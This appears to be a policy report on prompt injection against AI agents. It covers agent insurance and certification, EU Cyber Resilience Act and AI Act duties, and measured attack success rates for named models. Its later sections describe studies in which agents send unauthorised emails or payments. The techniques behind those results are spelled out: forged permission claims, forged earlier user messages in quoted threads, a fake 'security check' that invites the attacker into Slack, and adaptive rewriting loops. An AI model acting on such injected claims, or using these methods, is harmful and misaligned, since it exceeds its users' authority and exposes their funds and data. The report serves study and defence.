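AIUC insures only agents certified under AIUC-1, its own standard. Older standards are less demanding about results. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, requires firms to test reliability but sets no minimum score. Under AIUC-1, an agent must meet benchmarks in tests that outside assessors repeat every quarter. AIUC also revises the standard quarterly.

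Several of the controls would help with forged invoices. AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to a Financial Stability Board consultation, applies these controls to an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The operator restricts which tools the agent can use, limits the rate or size of transactions, and records every tool use. Assessors then try to make the agent exceed its authority. Human approval of sensitive actions is a supplemental control that firms may choose to add. A certified invoice agent might therefore pay $40,000 into a new account without human approval if the sum was within its limit.

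ElevenLabs, whose voice agents handle customer support, sales and scheduling, was the first company insured under a policy backed by the standard. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, including scenarios such as invented answers and prompt injection. The company says the insurance covers the agents' actions, such as misinforming a customer. Its announcement does not give the policy's limit or exclusions, or the share of tests the agents passed.

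Even a perfect score would leave considerable doubt. If the tests were spread evenly, each category had about 417. Suppose agents resisted all 417 injection attempts, and each attempt was an independent sample of the attacks they will face. An agent that real attacks fool 0.7% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of achieving that score (0.993<sup>417</sup>). If a company using that agent received 50 hostile messages in a year, it would have about a 30% chance of at least one hijacking that year. Criminals can succeed more often than a random sample of attacks would, because they can study an agent and reuse whatever works.

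Certification also applies only to a particular configuration of an agent. AIUC lists new tools, wider permissions and changed approval thresholds among the reasons to reassess an agent. ElevenLabs tells customers that agents built on its platform are up to 75% of the way to certification, so the company's own certification does not cover those agents.

A further difficulty is that AIUC plans to supply the insurance, the audits and the certification together (Fortune, 2025). A lenient standard would bring in more customers but also more claims, so AIUC has a strong reason to be strict only if it bears a substantial part of the losses.

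### Ten thousand claims at once

Insurers rely on most of their customers not having losses at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million to a hijacked agent. The insurer's expected loss is 10,000 × 0.01 × $1 million, or $100 million a year.

If the hijackings are independent, about 100 firms will suffer one in a typical year. The standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10 firms, so $130 million would cover the claims in more than 99% of years. Suppose instead that a single attack hijacks either every agent or none. The expected loss is still $100 million, but the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of owing $10 billion.

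This raises the price of cover even though the average loss has not changed. If premiums supply $100 million, the insurer needs another $9.9 billion in reserve to be sure of paying everyone. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the reserve costs $495 million a year. Each firm would have to pay $49,500 a year for the reserve, on top of its expected loss of $10,000.

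Agents fall somewhere between these extremes. According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80% of the market for the underlying models, so text that fools one company's agent may fool many others. Researchers have also demonstrated injections that spread from agent to agent, although none has yet caused a major loss. Differences in how companies configure their agents provide some protection. For example, a false change of bank details has no effect on an agent that can pay only the accounts on a locked list. Quick repairs also help, but they cannot be counted on, as the five-month wait over EchoLeak showed.

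An executive at the insurance broker Aon has said that the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 claims arising from one AI provider's error. Insurers have responded with low limits and exclusions. Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by failures of the upstream model. For prompt injection, that exclusion could remove most of the cover, because every hijacking depends partly on the model's failure to separate instructions from data, and an insurer could blame the model's developer each time. An exclusion limited to events that hit many firms at once would still cover one firm's loss from a forged invoice.

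### Whether cyber insurance improved security

Cyber insurance is the nearest precedent for using insurers to control digital risks. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, on the OECD's AI policy site, describes it favorably. Applicants for cyber cover have to describe their safeguards in detail, and those with good ones pay less. Insurers also came to agree on some minimum controls, such as a second proof of identity at login. This shows that insurers asked for better security, but it doesn't show whether their customers suffered fewer breaches as a result.

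Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in 2025 that cyber insurers had largely failed as regulators. As Allen recounts their findings, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked for shallow safeguards and enforced them inconsistently. They also reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance the criminals. Allen accepts the criticism but blames missing infrastructure, since insurers had no good way to inspect their customers' security and did not pool data on incidents.

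Trout and colleagues, who are much more hopeful about insurance, report some of the same problems. They think insurers might have blunted the ransomware surge that drove up premiums in 2020 and 2021 if they had been able to require basic controls earlier. They also cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits. The same practice would make it harder to learn from attacks on agents.

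The success in anaesthesia may not carry over either, because criminals look for ways around each new safeguard, while the hazards doctors faced did not adapt to their precautions. Insurers may also know too little about the agents they already cover. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one business in five reported mature governance of autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, but the gap suggests that many underwriters are too confident. On this record, insurers can help spread safeguards that others have shown to work, but there is little reason to expect them to control the risk alone.

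### Proposals for public support

Allen thinks government could supply the incident data that cyber insurers lacked. He would have NIST run a voluntary, anonymous database of AI incidents, and a statute would require reports of severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Insurers could use the data to estimate how often agents fail and how much the failures cost. He would also set a deadline for insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI, as Lloyd's did for cyber risks from 2019. Some customers would learn that they had no cover, but before they suffered a loss.

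Allen also proposes that governments license independent organisations to verify AI systems, as Connecticut plans to do in a pilot from July 2027. Fathom, the nonprofit that devised this model, paid for his research. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who favours strict liability, has objected that developers who choose and pay their own verifiers will look for lenient ones, as bond sellers did with credit rating agencies before the 2007–08 financial crisis. Allen answers that a public licence and conflict-of-interest rules would restrain the verifiers, and that an insurer relying on their work would still have its own money at risk.

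Allen proposes a federal backstop, under which the government would pay for losses above a certain level. He prefers the layered model used for nuclear power to the terrorism model, which Trout and colleagues say works as a subsidy and has encouraged carelessness. In their sketch for AI, about $500 million of private insurance would pay first, then an industry-funded pool in the low tens of billions, and then the government. In the $10 billion example, private insurers would pay the first $500 million and the pool would pay the other $9.5 billion, leaving nothing for taxpayers to pay.

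Congress would have to define the disaster in advance. The drug company Merck and its insurers spent years in dispute over roughly $1.4 billion of losses from NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack, because the insurers said an exclusion for acts of war applied. Allen suggests covering a defined category of "foundation model failure". That wording might not cover a wave of hijackings made possible by weak default permissions in one popular payments product, since the underlying model would have behaved no worse than before.

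Two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, think fears about whether AI is insurable are exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to grow as it did for cyber risks. Allen replies that if they are right, the government backstop will never be used and will cost nothing. But firms that expect the government to pay for a disaster have less reason to prevent one, even if the disaster never comes. Making the industry pay first would reduce that problem but not remove it.

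None of these measures would make a firm buy insurance. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) propose requiring it for certain uses of AI, much as most drivers must insure their cars. Firms could then no longer avoid an insurer's conditions by going uninsured. But if every insurer refused to cover one of these uses, no firm could lawfully use an agent for it, and private companies would have imposed a ban that no legislature had voted for.

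## The case for legal limits on what agents may do

Insurers can keep agents out of some kinds of work by refusing cover, but they decide based on profit. Supporters of legal limits want legislators or regulators to decide instead, before an agent causes harm. The law would deny certain powers to certain agents even if the maker, the buyer and the insurer all accepted the risk.

The argument begins with losses that money cannot repair. If a hijacked agent publishes a clinic's patient records, damages will not make them private again. If it opens the wrong valve at a chemical plant and kills people, a court can only award money to their families. The threat of damages also does little to deter a small developer that could not pay them.

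Courts and insurers struggle to estimate how likely a hijacking is, but a legislator can limit the loss without that estimate. Suppose the law capped what an agent could pay out without a person's approval at $1,000 a day, and ordinary software outside the model enforced the cap. A hijacked invoice agent could then lose at most $7,000 in a week, however many attacks succeeded.

David C of the NCSC advises designers to assume that a successful attacker can do whatever someone with direct access to the agent's tools could do. On that assumption, a legislator deciding whether to let an agent that reads strangers' email control a valve should ask whether a stranger should be allowed to control it.

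### Bans, forbidden combinations and documented limits

The strictest proposal is to ban agents from some uses altogether. David C comes close to this in advising against using language models in systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. This advice is much narrower than giving up language models, because it excludes them only from systems in which a single successful attack would be intolerable, such as the chemical plant. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports wide agreement that only giving up language models would avoid the attacks entirely, but considers that no longer really possible.

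The test is advisory and leaves each organisation to judge what it can tolerate. A company may easily tolerate a leak of its suppliers' prices, because the suppliers bear the loss. A statute would have to name the forbidden uses or appoint someone to decide on behalf of outsiders.

Governments have restricted some agents by name. In March 2026 Chinese authorities warned government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, not to install OpenClaw on office computers. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine and can reach its files and accounts. The warning did not stop the public from using the program. A month earlier the Dutch data protection authority had advised people not to run OpenClaw on systems that hold sensitive or confidential data.

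A less drastic approach is to forbid certain combinations of access. David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads something, its privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote it. A stranger may send the company an invoice but may not pay it from the company's account, so an agent that reads strangers' invoices could prepare a payment but not make it.

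Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" is more permissive. An agent working without supervision may have any two of three abilities: reading untrusted material, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside. For example, it could read strangers' email and the company's private files if it could not change anything or send anything out. The invoice agent has all three abilities, so a person would have to supervise it. Both rules are engineering advice, but a legislature could adopt either.

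European payment law already contains a limit of this kind. A bank must normally obtain two independent proofs of identity before making an online transfer, and must tie the approval to a particular amount and payee. If hidden text changed the payee afterwards, the approval would no longer be valid. The law exempts small sums, payees the customer has marked as trusted, and some corporate payment systems, so the rule might not cover the invoice agent.

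The lightest limits would let makers decide what an agent can access, but require them to document the decision and justify it to the authorities. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which regulates the security of hardware and software, largely takes this approach.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act covers

Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), it covers software that users download, install or otherwise run on their own side, but usually not software that runs remotely. *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by the German security consultancy SCHUTZWERK, explains that a remote service still counts as part of a covered product if the product needs the service for one of its functions and the manufacturer developed the service's software or is responsible for it.

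A browser agent such as Atlas would therefore probably be covered, along with the OpenAI model that runs it remotely. An invoice agent that a company uses through a web page probably would not be, although it could lose far more money.

Browsers also face stricter checks than most software. The Act's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists them among "important" products. A browser maker may assess its own product only if it applies recognised standards or holds a suitable certificate. Otherwise it must use an outside assessor.

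### Whether an incurable weakness breaches the Act

Annex I requires manufacturers to put products on the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". Read strictly, this could make it unlawful to sell a new browser agent. The Act defines a vulnerability as any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, and treats it as exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". The definition makes no exception for weaknesses that cannot be fixed. Prompt injection seems to meet every part of it. It is publicly known, and EchoLeak showed that it can work against a widely used product.

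The more permissive reading relies on the words around the requirement, which applies "on the basis of the cybersecurity risk assessment" and "where applicable". The general standard in the same annex is an "appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks". The European Commission's *FAQs on the CRA*, a staff document that does not state the Commission's official position, explain that products need not be free of all vulnerabilities. Whether a flaw is exploitable depends on circumstances such as what access an attacker needs and whether other controls already prevent exploitation.

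The FAQs give the example of a smartphone whose password check an attacker can bypass only by opening the phone and using a laser. The manufacturer may conclude that this attack is impractical. An agent's maker could not make the same argument about prompt injection, because anyone can send an email, so it would have to rely on other controls. For example, if a browser agent cannot send messages or spend money without the user's approval, hidden text might fool the model but gain the attacker little.

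According to Orrick's summary, the Commission's formal guidance of 27 July 2026 states that manufacturers cannot eliminate all cybersecurity risk, but may sell a product only if they have sufficiently addressed the risk that remains. If the available measures are not enough, manufacturers may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. For an agent, that could mean removing its ability to make payments.

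Manufacturers cannot justify the remaining risk solely by citing cost, commercial strategy or their own appetite for risk, and they cannot use a vague disclaimer to pass an unsolved design problem to the customer. SCHUTZWERK gives the example of a control system whose manual restricts it to trusted networks. That instruction does not replace a login on the controls. By the same reasoning, advice to watch for suspicious behaviour would not replace an approval step in a browser agent. The guidance is not binding, but in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), Jones Day expects the authorities that enforce the Act to consult it.

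The permissive reading fits the text better. The strict one gives little effect to the words about risk assessment, and would keep even a harmless web summariser off the market. But under the permissive reading, the maker of a powerful agent would still have to do a good deal to comply. Subject to the same risk assessment, the Act's text on EUR-Lex also requires secure default settings, a limited attack surface, measures to reduce the impact of an incident, and protection of data and commands against manipulation the user has not authorised. The maker of an agent that could pay any account by default would find these requirements hard to meet.

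A specific attack is also different from the general weakness to prompt injection. If a maker's testers find an email that reliably makes the agent send out private files, the maker knows of an exploitable vulnerability in the ordinary sense and should block that attack before release. This could tempt makers not to look for such attacks, but the Act requires a documented risk assessment and regular, effective security tests.

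After release, the manufacturer must deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. It does not have to patch every one. The European Commission's FAQs list other remedies, including instructions for switching off an affected feature. A manufacturer that could not stop a new attack on its browser agent might therefore tell users to disconnect the agent from their email.

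Article 57 of the Act also lets national authorities order a product off the market even if it complies with every requirement. They must first find both a significant cybersecurity risk, meaning a high likelihood of an incident with severe effects, and a danger to health, essential services or another public interest. This power would suit an agent that met every requirement but still left hospitals exposed. Makers that break the essential requirements face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

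### Reporting attacks within 24 hours

The Act's reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on the market. A manufacturer must report any vulnerability in its product when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission. It must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through an online platform described in ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Manufacturers must also tell affected users and, under a separate duty, report severe incidents.

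A flaw like EchoLeak would probably not count as actively exploited, because researchers found it before any known criminal did. SCHUTZWERK reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency does not treat a published attack as active exploitation if nobody has seen criminals use it. The reporting deadline starts to run only once the manufacturer is reasonably certain of the exploitation. If an agent is hijacked, reaching that certainty could take weeks, because the logs may show only an authorised agent doing its job.

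The duty is also poorly suited to a weakness that cannot be fixed. Criminals can reword the same attack indefinitely, and the Act does not specify whether each new version is a new vulnerability. A maker would overwhelm the authorities if it reported every rewording, but would tell them almost nothing if it reported prompt injection only once. Reporting by method and effect, such as "hidden text in an invoice changed the payee", would be more useful.

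Even imperfect reports could supply some of the missing evidence about how often attacks happen. ENISA must report on trends every two years to the group in which EU governments cooperate on cybersecurity, with the first report due by September 2028. The Act also reduces the incentive to keep quiet, because reporting alone does not increase a manufacturer's liability. Micro and small firms face no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline.

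### Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products, and systems used for sensitive purposes such as recruitment. David C describes a system that scores job applicants, one of whom hides text in a CV telling the system to approve it for interview. That system would normally be high-risk. The invoice agent probably would not be, because paying suppliers is not on the Act's list of sensitive purposes.

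Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks until those that remain are "acceptable", individually and together. The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those it cannot eliminate and inform the organisations that use the system. The article therefore allows for risks that cannot be eliminated, but it does not define how much risk is acceptable.

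Another clause limits Article 9 to risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce. A provider can reduce the harm from prompt injection even if nobody can cure the weakness, so the clause gives it little basis for arguing that Article 9 does not apply. For example, the CV scorer's maker could prevent it from rejecting or inviting anyone until a recruiter has read the CV.

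Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities, and providers must, where appropriate, take measures against inputs designed to make a model err. As with the Cyber Resilience Act, this is better read as allowing some remaining risk, which the provider must justify, than as a strict bar on any system that hidden text can hijack. The article requires security measures appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, which would make little sense if it demanded immunity.

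Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) report in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU has delayed these duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The earlier date applies to the CV scorer, and the later one to systems covered through product safety law. If a high-risk system also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, meeting that Act's essential requirements and documenting the result will satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity rules, though not its rules on accuracy and robustness.

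Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that Article 15 suits agents. They argue that accuracy presupposes a correct answer, and that an agent allocating scarce housing assistance has no such answer when it balances efficiency, fairness and local priorities. They think robustness comes closest to capturing what matters, but is hard to achieve in practice. This criticism applies more to unreliable agents than to hijacked ones, because when a stranger hijacks an agent to redirect a payment, everyone can agree on what the agent should have done.

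Their other criticisms matter more for prompt injection. They find that the Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse, while the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models calls for extensive security measures. But the code applies to model developers, who cannot foresee every risk created when another firm connects the model to particular tools. The developer of the model inside an invoice agent may never learn that the agent can access a bank account.

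### What official guidance asks for

Officials have also published advice specifically about agents. In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority issued a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. FINRA, which supervises American brokerage firms, covered agents in its 2026 oversight report. The allied cyber agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the guidance with the procurement scenario. NIST asked the public in January how to constrain and monitor agents' access, and began a programme to develop agent standards the next month.

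| Body | What it asks about permissions | Whether it binds |
|---|---|---|
| UK NCSC | Withhold privileged tools from a model that reads strangers' text | No |
| Allied cyber agencies | Start with low-risk tasks and avoid broad or unrestricted access | No |
| NIST | Grant only the access a task needs, under its general security controls | On federal agencies; voluntary for private firms |
| Singapore | Limit tools and data in advance, with human approval at important points | No |
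| FINRA | Consider restricting what agents can do and where a person should oversee them | Creates no new duties, but existing rules on supervision apply |

All five favour limiting an agent's access, which suggests that the principle is no longer controversial among officials. Guidance can also gain legal force indirectly, because a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care may ask why the company ignored advice that several governments had published.

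American bank regulators have been more hesitant. In April 2026 they revised their main guidance on the risks of financial models but excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", according to *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026). Banks are to manage agents under their general risk practices instead.

Other financial law can still apply to the result of an attack. A US lender that rejects an applicant must accurately state its reasons. Guda and colleagues explain that a lender could break this rule if injected text silently changed the decision, even if nobody suffered further harm. Their system for checking customers' identities reduced exposure to injection by showing the model only selected fields from each document, but an attacker could still hide instructions in one of those fields.

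### Rules that date quickly

Critics argue that technology will make any fixed limit outdated, and they have a good example in the AI Act. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, before language-model agents were in wide use, and its duties for high-risk systems will start more than six years later. A detailed rule about today's agents could be obsolete before it applied, or could stay in force after it was no longer needed. If someone built a model that reliably separated instructions from data, a compulsory phone call before every new payment might only waste time.

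Supporters can answer that broad requirements last longer. The Cyber Resilience Act does not mention prompt injection, but its duty to reduce the impact of incidents still applies to agents. Rules about actions also go out of date more slowly than rules about models, because sending money to a stranger will be risky whichever model does it. A legislature could add a review date, or exempt agents that pass a demanding test. Broad wording does create uncertainty, as the two readings of "known exploitable vulnerabilities" show.

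### Agents without a fixed purpose

The AI Act classifies systems partly by their intended use, but the same general-purpose agent can plan a holiday and rank job applicants. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 that would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk unless the provider clearly excluded high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if other materials indicated that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

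If a company adapts a general-purpose agent for recruitment, it can become the legal provider and take on the duties for high-risk systems. The original maker must then help with documents, known limitations and testing, unless it "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt the agent for high-risk use. The original maker is best able to explain the agent's weaknesses, but it could avoid having to do so by adding a sentence to its instructions.

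Limits based on access avoid some of this difficulty. An official can see that an agent is connected to a payments system without deciding what the agent is for. The approach works less well for browser agents, because a browser can reach almost anything. Once the user logs in to a bank, an agent that was only reading web pages may be able to pay people, even without a separate payment tool. A rule for browser agents would have to restrict particular actions, such as confirming a transfer, or keep the agent out of the user's logged-in accounts.

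### Limits that exist only on paper

A company can also document a strict limit and then ignore it. Guda and colleagues found that the financial institution's systems for managing staff access had no procedure for giving an agent only the permissions its task required, and in practice agents ran on service accounts with far more power than any single task needed. The system also logged the agents' actions, but nobody could match the logs to the decisions those actions had influenced, a problem that a regulator would have missed by asking only whether logs existed.

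European rules leave room for similar failures. The Cyber Resilience Act lets most manufacturers assess their own products. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that the AI Act gives providers wide discretion and gives industry a large role in writing the standards, while governments struggle to pay for the expertise needed for supervision. A regulator without engineers may have to accept a well-written risk assessment.

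But inspectors can check a permission more easily than a model's resistance to hidden text. At the financial institution, reviews of access rights found permissions that no job role justified, without anyone having to mount an attack. The Cyber Resilience Act gives authorities access to manufacturers' internal documents and lets them buy products under a cover identity during coordinated inspections. An inspector could install a browser agent as an ordinary customer, send it an email with hidden instructions, and see what it can do.

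## Whether the exposure can be removed or made small enough

The right legal response to an agent whose exposure "cannot be eliminated" depends on how often attacks succeed, which might be half the time or one time in a million. An inspector who sends a browser agent one hostile email learns whether that email works, but not how often other attacks would. Suppose a company receives 50 hostile invoices a year, with $40,000 at stake in each. If half the attacks succeed, it can expect to lose $1 million a year. A warning would hardly help, insurance would cost more than the agent is worth, and a legislator would have good reason to forbid the agent from making unsupervised payments. If one attack in a million succeeds, the expected loss is $2 a year. Strict liability would then barely change the agent's price, and a compulsory phone call before every new payment would cost far more than it saved.

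### Why separating instructions from data would not be enough

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that some attacks would still work even if someone fixed the model's inability to tell instructions from data, which is the usual explanation for prompt injection. In one of their examples, an email requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The statement about approval is a factual claim rather than an instruction, and the right response depends on whether it is true. An agent that ignored all such claims would also refuse refunds that the department head had approved.

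In contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, the norms of a setting determine whether information may properly pass from one party to another. The norms concern who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is, and on what condition it may pass, such as consent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian build on this theory by applying the same five tests to an agent's actions. When an email asks the invoice agent to use a new bank account, the agent has to work out who is really asking, who will get the money, whose money it is, what kind of action this is, and who authorised it.

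1. The agent judges whether an action is appropriate from what it can observe, and it can verify only part of that.
2. For anything it cannot verify, an attacker can supply a false version that would justify the action if it were true. A forged quotation can make a stranger's request look like the user's own, and an invented company policy can supply the permission.
3. The agent cannot tell the false message from an honest one, so it has to treat them alike.
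4. If it acts, it serves the attacker whenever the claim is false. If it refuses, it fails the user whenever the claim is true.

An attacker can also leave those facts alone and instead influence the agent's judgement of what is worth doing. The sender of an email might ask the agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and may take its business elsewhere. If that is true, confirming the meeting helps the user.

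Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian call this argument informal, because mathematics cannot determine which social norm makes an action appropriate. In an appendix they prove a narrower result about an agent that acts on a certain message with probability q. In one possible world the message is honest, and in another an attacker has produced exactly the same evidence. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so q is the same in both. Its chance of obeying the attacker is q and its chance of failing the honest sender is 1 − q, so the two always add up to 1. For example, an agent that refuses 99% of such requests blocks 99% of the attacks but also 99% of the legitimate requests.

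The proof does not show that such a pair of worlds exists for any particular agent. A phone call to the supplier's known number would distinguish an honest change of bank details from a forged one, and a cryptographic signature could too. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this, but answer that each check covers only some claims, while attackers can keep inventing new ones. Their conclusion therefore applies to agents that must act alone on claims they cannot check. It also does not establish how large the problem is. If only one such request in 10,000 is forged, an agent that always acts will be wrong on one request in 10,000, and a human clerk with the same evidence could do no better.

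### From under 1% to 96.7%

The same researchers tested how far current models fall short of even that standard. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails to an assistant that could send replies, and the emails in each pair differed in only one clause. One email claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply, for example under company policy, while the other said that an automatic reply would be fine. When the user had asked only for a summary, the assistant should have sent nothing in either case.

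Two of Meta's injection detectors could not tell the versions apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Llama 3.3, an open model, sent unauthorised replies to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection, did so for 88.2%. Yet neither model sent anything in response to 4,300 cruder attacks that people had written for a public contest. The researchers suggest that the training may have taught SecAlign to resist the typical wording of an attack, which the emails claiming authority avoided.

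The researchers then let an attacker learn from its failures. The original emails had induced Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorised reply in 0.67% of cases. A second copy of the model, acting as the attacker, received the assistant's standing instructions and rewrote its email after each refusal. It had three independent runs of up to 15 emails in each of 150 scenarios. The success rate rose to 96.7%, and the attacker's first email worked 61.4% of the time. Its most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user inside a quoted thread. In one case the assistant had recognised the plain version of an email as a prompt injection, but when the email included forged permission, it described that permission as something the user had "explicitly stated". The researchers also tried the best emails, unchanged, on models the attacker had never practised against. The emails worked on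 Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 89.3% and GPT-5.4 in 63.3%.

This is strong evidence that a low success rate for fixed attacks can mean very little. It is weaker evidence about products, because the researchers tested models with a simple email tool and without the filters a vendor might add. They also counted any unauthorised reply as a successful attack, and a confirmation email usually does less damage than a $40,000 payment. Persuasion without forged permission rarely worked on Sonnet 4.6. It worked on GPT-5.2 in 79.0% of cases, but the attacker sometimes broke its own rules by inventing the user's consent, so the researchers treat that figure as illustrative.

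Agents sent unapproved messages much less often when users gave clearer instructions. In 100 further scenarios with no attacker, a colleague's email asked for both an authorised internal task and a message to an outsider that the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of them, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had said that external messages needed approval, GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 12%, and GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 never did.

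### Attacks on twelve published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had already found the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks in the research literature. They attacked 12 recent defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the team's adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

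In the adaptive search, an attacker tries a text, measures how close it came to working, then keeps the most promising versions and changes them again. In some of the tests a language model wrote the variations, and a contest with more than 500 participants supplied human-written ones. The defences included Spotlighting, which uses special markers to set trusted text apart, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted material to keep the model focused on it. A standard set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. One successful text said that the agent had to complete a security check before it could do the user's task, and the "check" was to invite the attacker to the company's Slack workspace. Repeating the user's request does not help against that attack,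 because the agent treats the invitation as a step in carrying out the request.

Nasr and colleagues showed that developers had not tested these defences hard enough, but not what resources a criminal would need to break them. They gave their attackers ample computing power, and say they were not studying how hard any particular defence is to break. They also attacked each defence in isolation, whereas a product can combine several. Tests of finished products can also be too weak. A researcher has reported attack success rates of 60 to 80%, on a small sample, against a product that had scored 0.00% in a commissioned test.

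### How far the rates have fallen

Newer models and safeguards nevertheless resist known attacks much better. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a browser test with 129 scenarios and ten attempts at each. "Auto mode" combines a filter that inspects what the agent reads with one that blocks dangerous actions. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models used step-by-step reasoning.

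| Model | Without safeguards | With auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |

Capability alone evidently does not make a model resistant to prompt injection. Mythos 5 shares its underlying model with Fable 5, which was then Anthropic's most capable generally available model, yet it did almost as badly as the older Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5, a weaker model, did best. A good result on one test also does not guarantee a good result on another. Anthropic had reported in June that Mythos 5 had the best score yet on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark. The safeguards made more difference than the choice of model. They cut the rate for Opus 4.8 by a factor of almost 400, while replacing that model with Opus 5 cut it by a factor of about nine.

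No attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios, which is a good result, but it leaves the same kind of doubt as a perfect score in AIUC's certification tests. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of those that agents will face, up to 2.3% of all such scenarios could be vulnerable, at the 95% confidence level.

Gray Swan's benchmark allows comparisons between companies. It uses attacks from public contests that had worked on several models. The figures below are an attacker's chance of success within 15 attempts. The July figure for Fable 5 comes from The Decoder, and the rest come from Anthropic's July card and its September card for Fable 5.1. Gray Swan enlarged the test between the two dates, so a change from one column to the next does not mean a model became worse.

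| Model | Developer | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% | |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% | |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% | |
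| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% | |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% | |

Most of the other companies' models in the September test had attack success rates between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested them through their public services, which may include extra safeguards, and tested Anthropic's models without protections specific to prompt injection. Anthropic's lead is therefore unlikely to come from better filters. The gap between companies is also so large that legislators can't rely on a single attack rate for "current models".

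Later models have continued the trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but also that the new model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. In October, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported progress in the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% against indirect attacks, so it still seems to let through nearly 3% of them, though this test was different from Gray Swan's.

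### The same model against a stronger attacker

Results against adaptive attackers are mixed. Gray Swan also makes Shade, an automated attacker that improves with practice. In July, Shade succeeded in 7.14% of its attempts to hijack Opus 4.8 through a graphical desktop and 0.54% of its attempts against Opus 5. By September, according to Anthropic, it had succeeded in only two of 2,800 attempts (0.07%) against Fable 5.1. The desktop test has just 14 scenarios, but the improvement is large.

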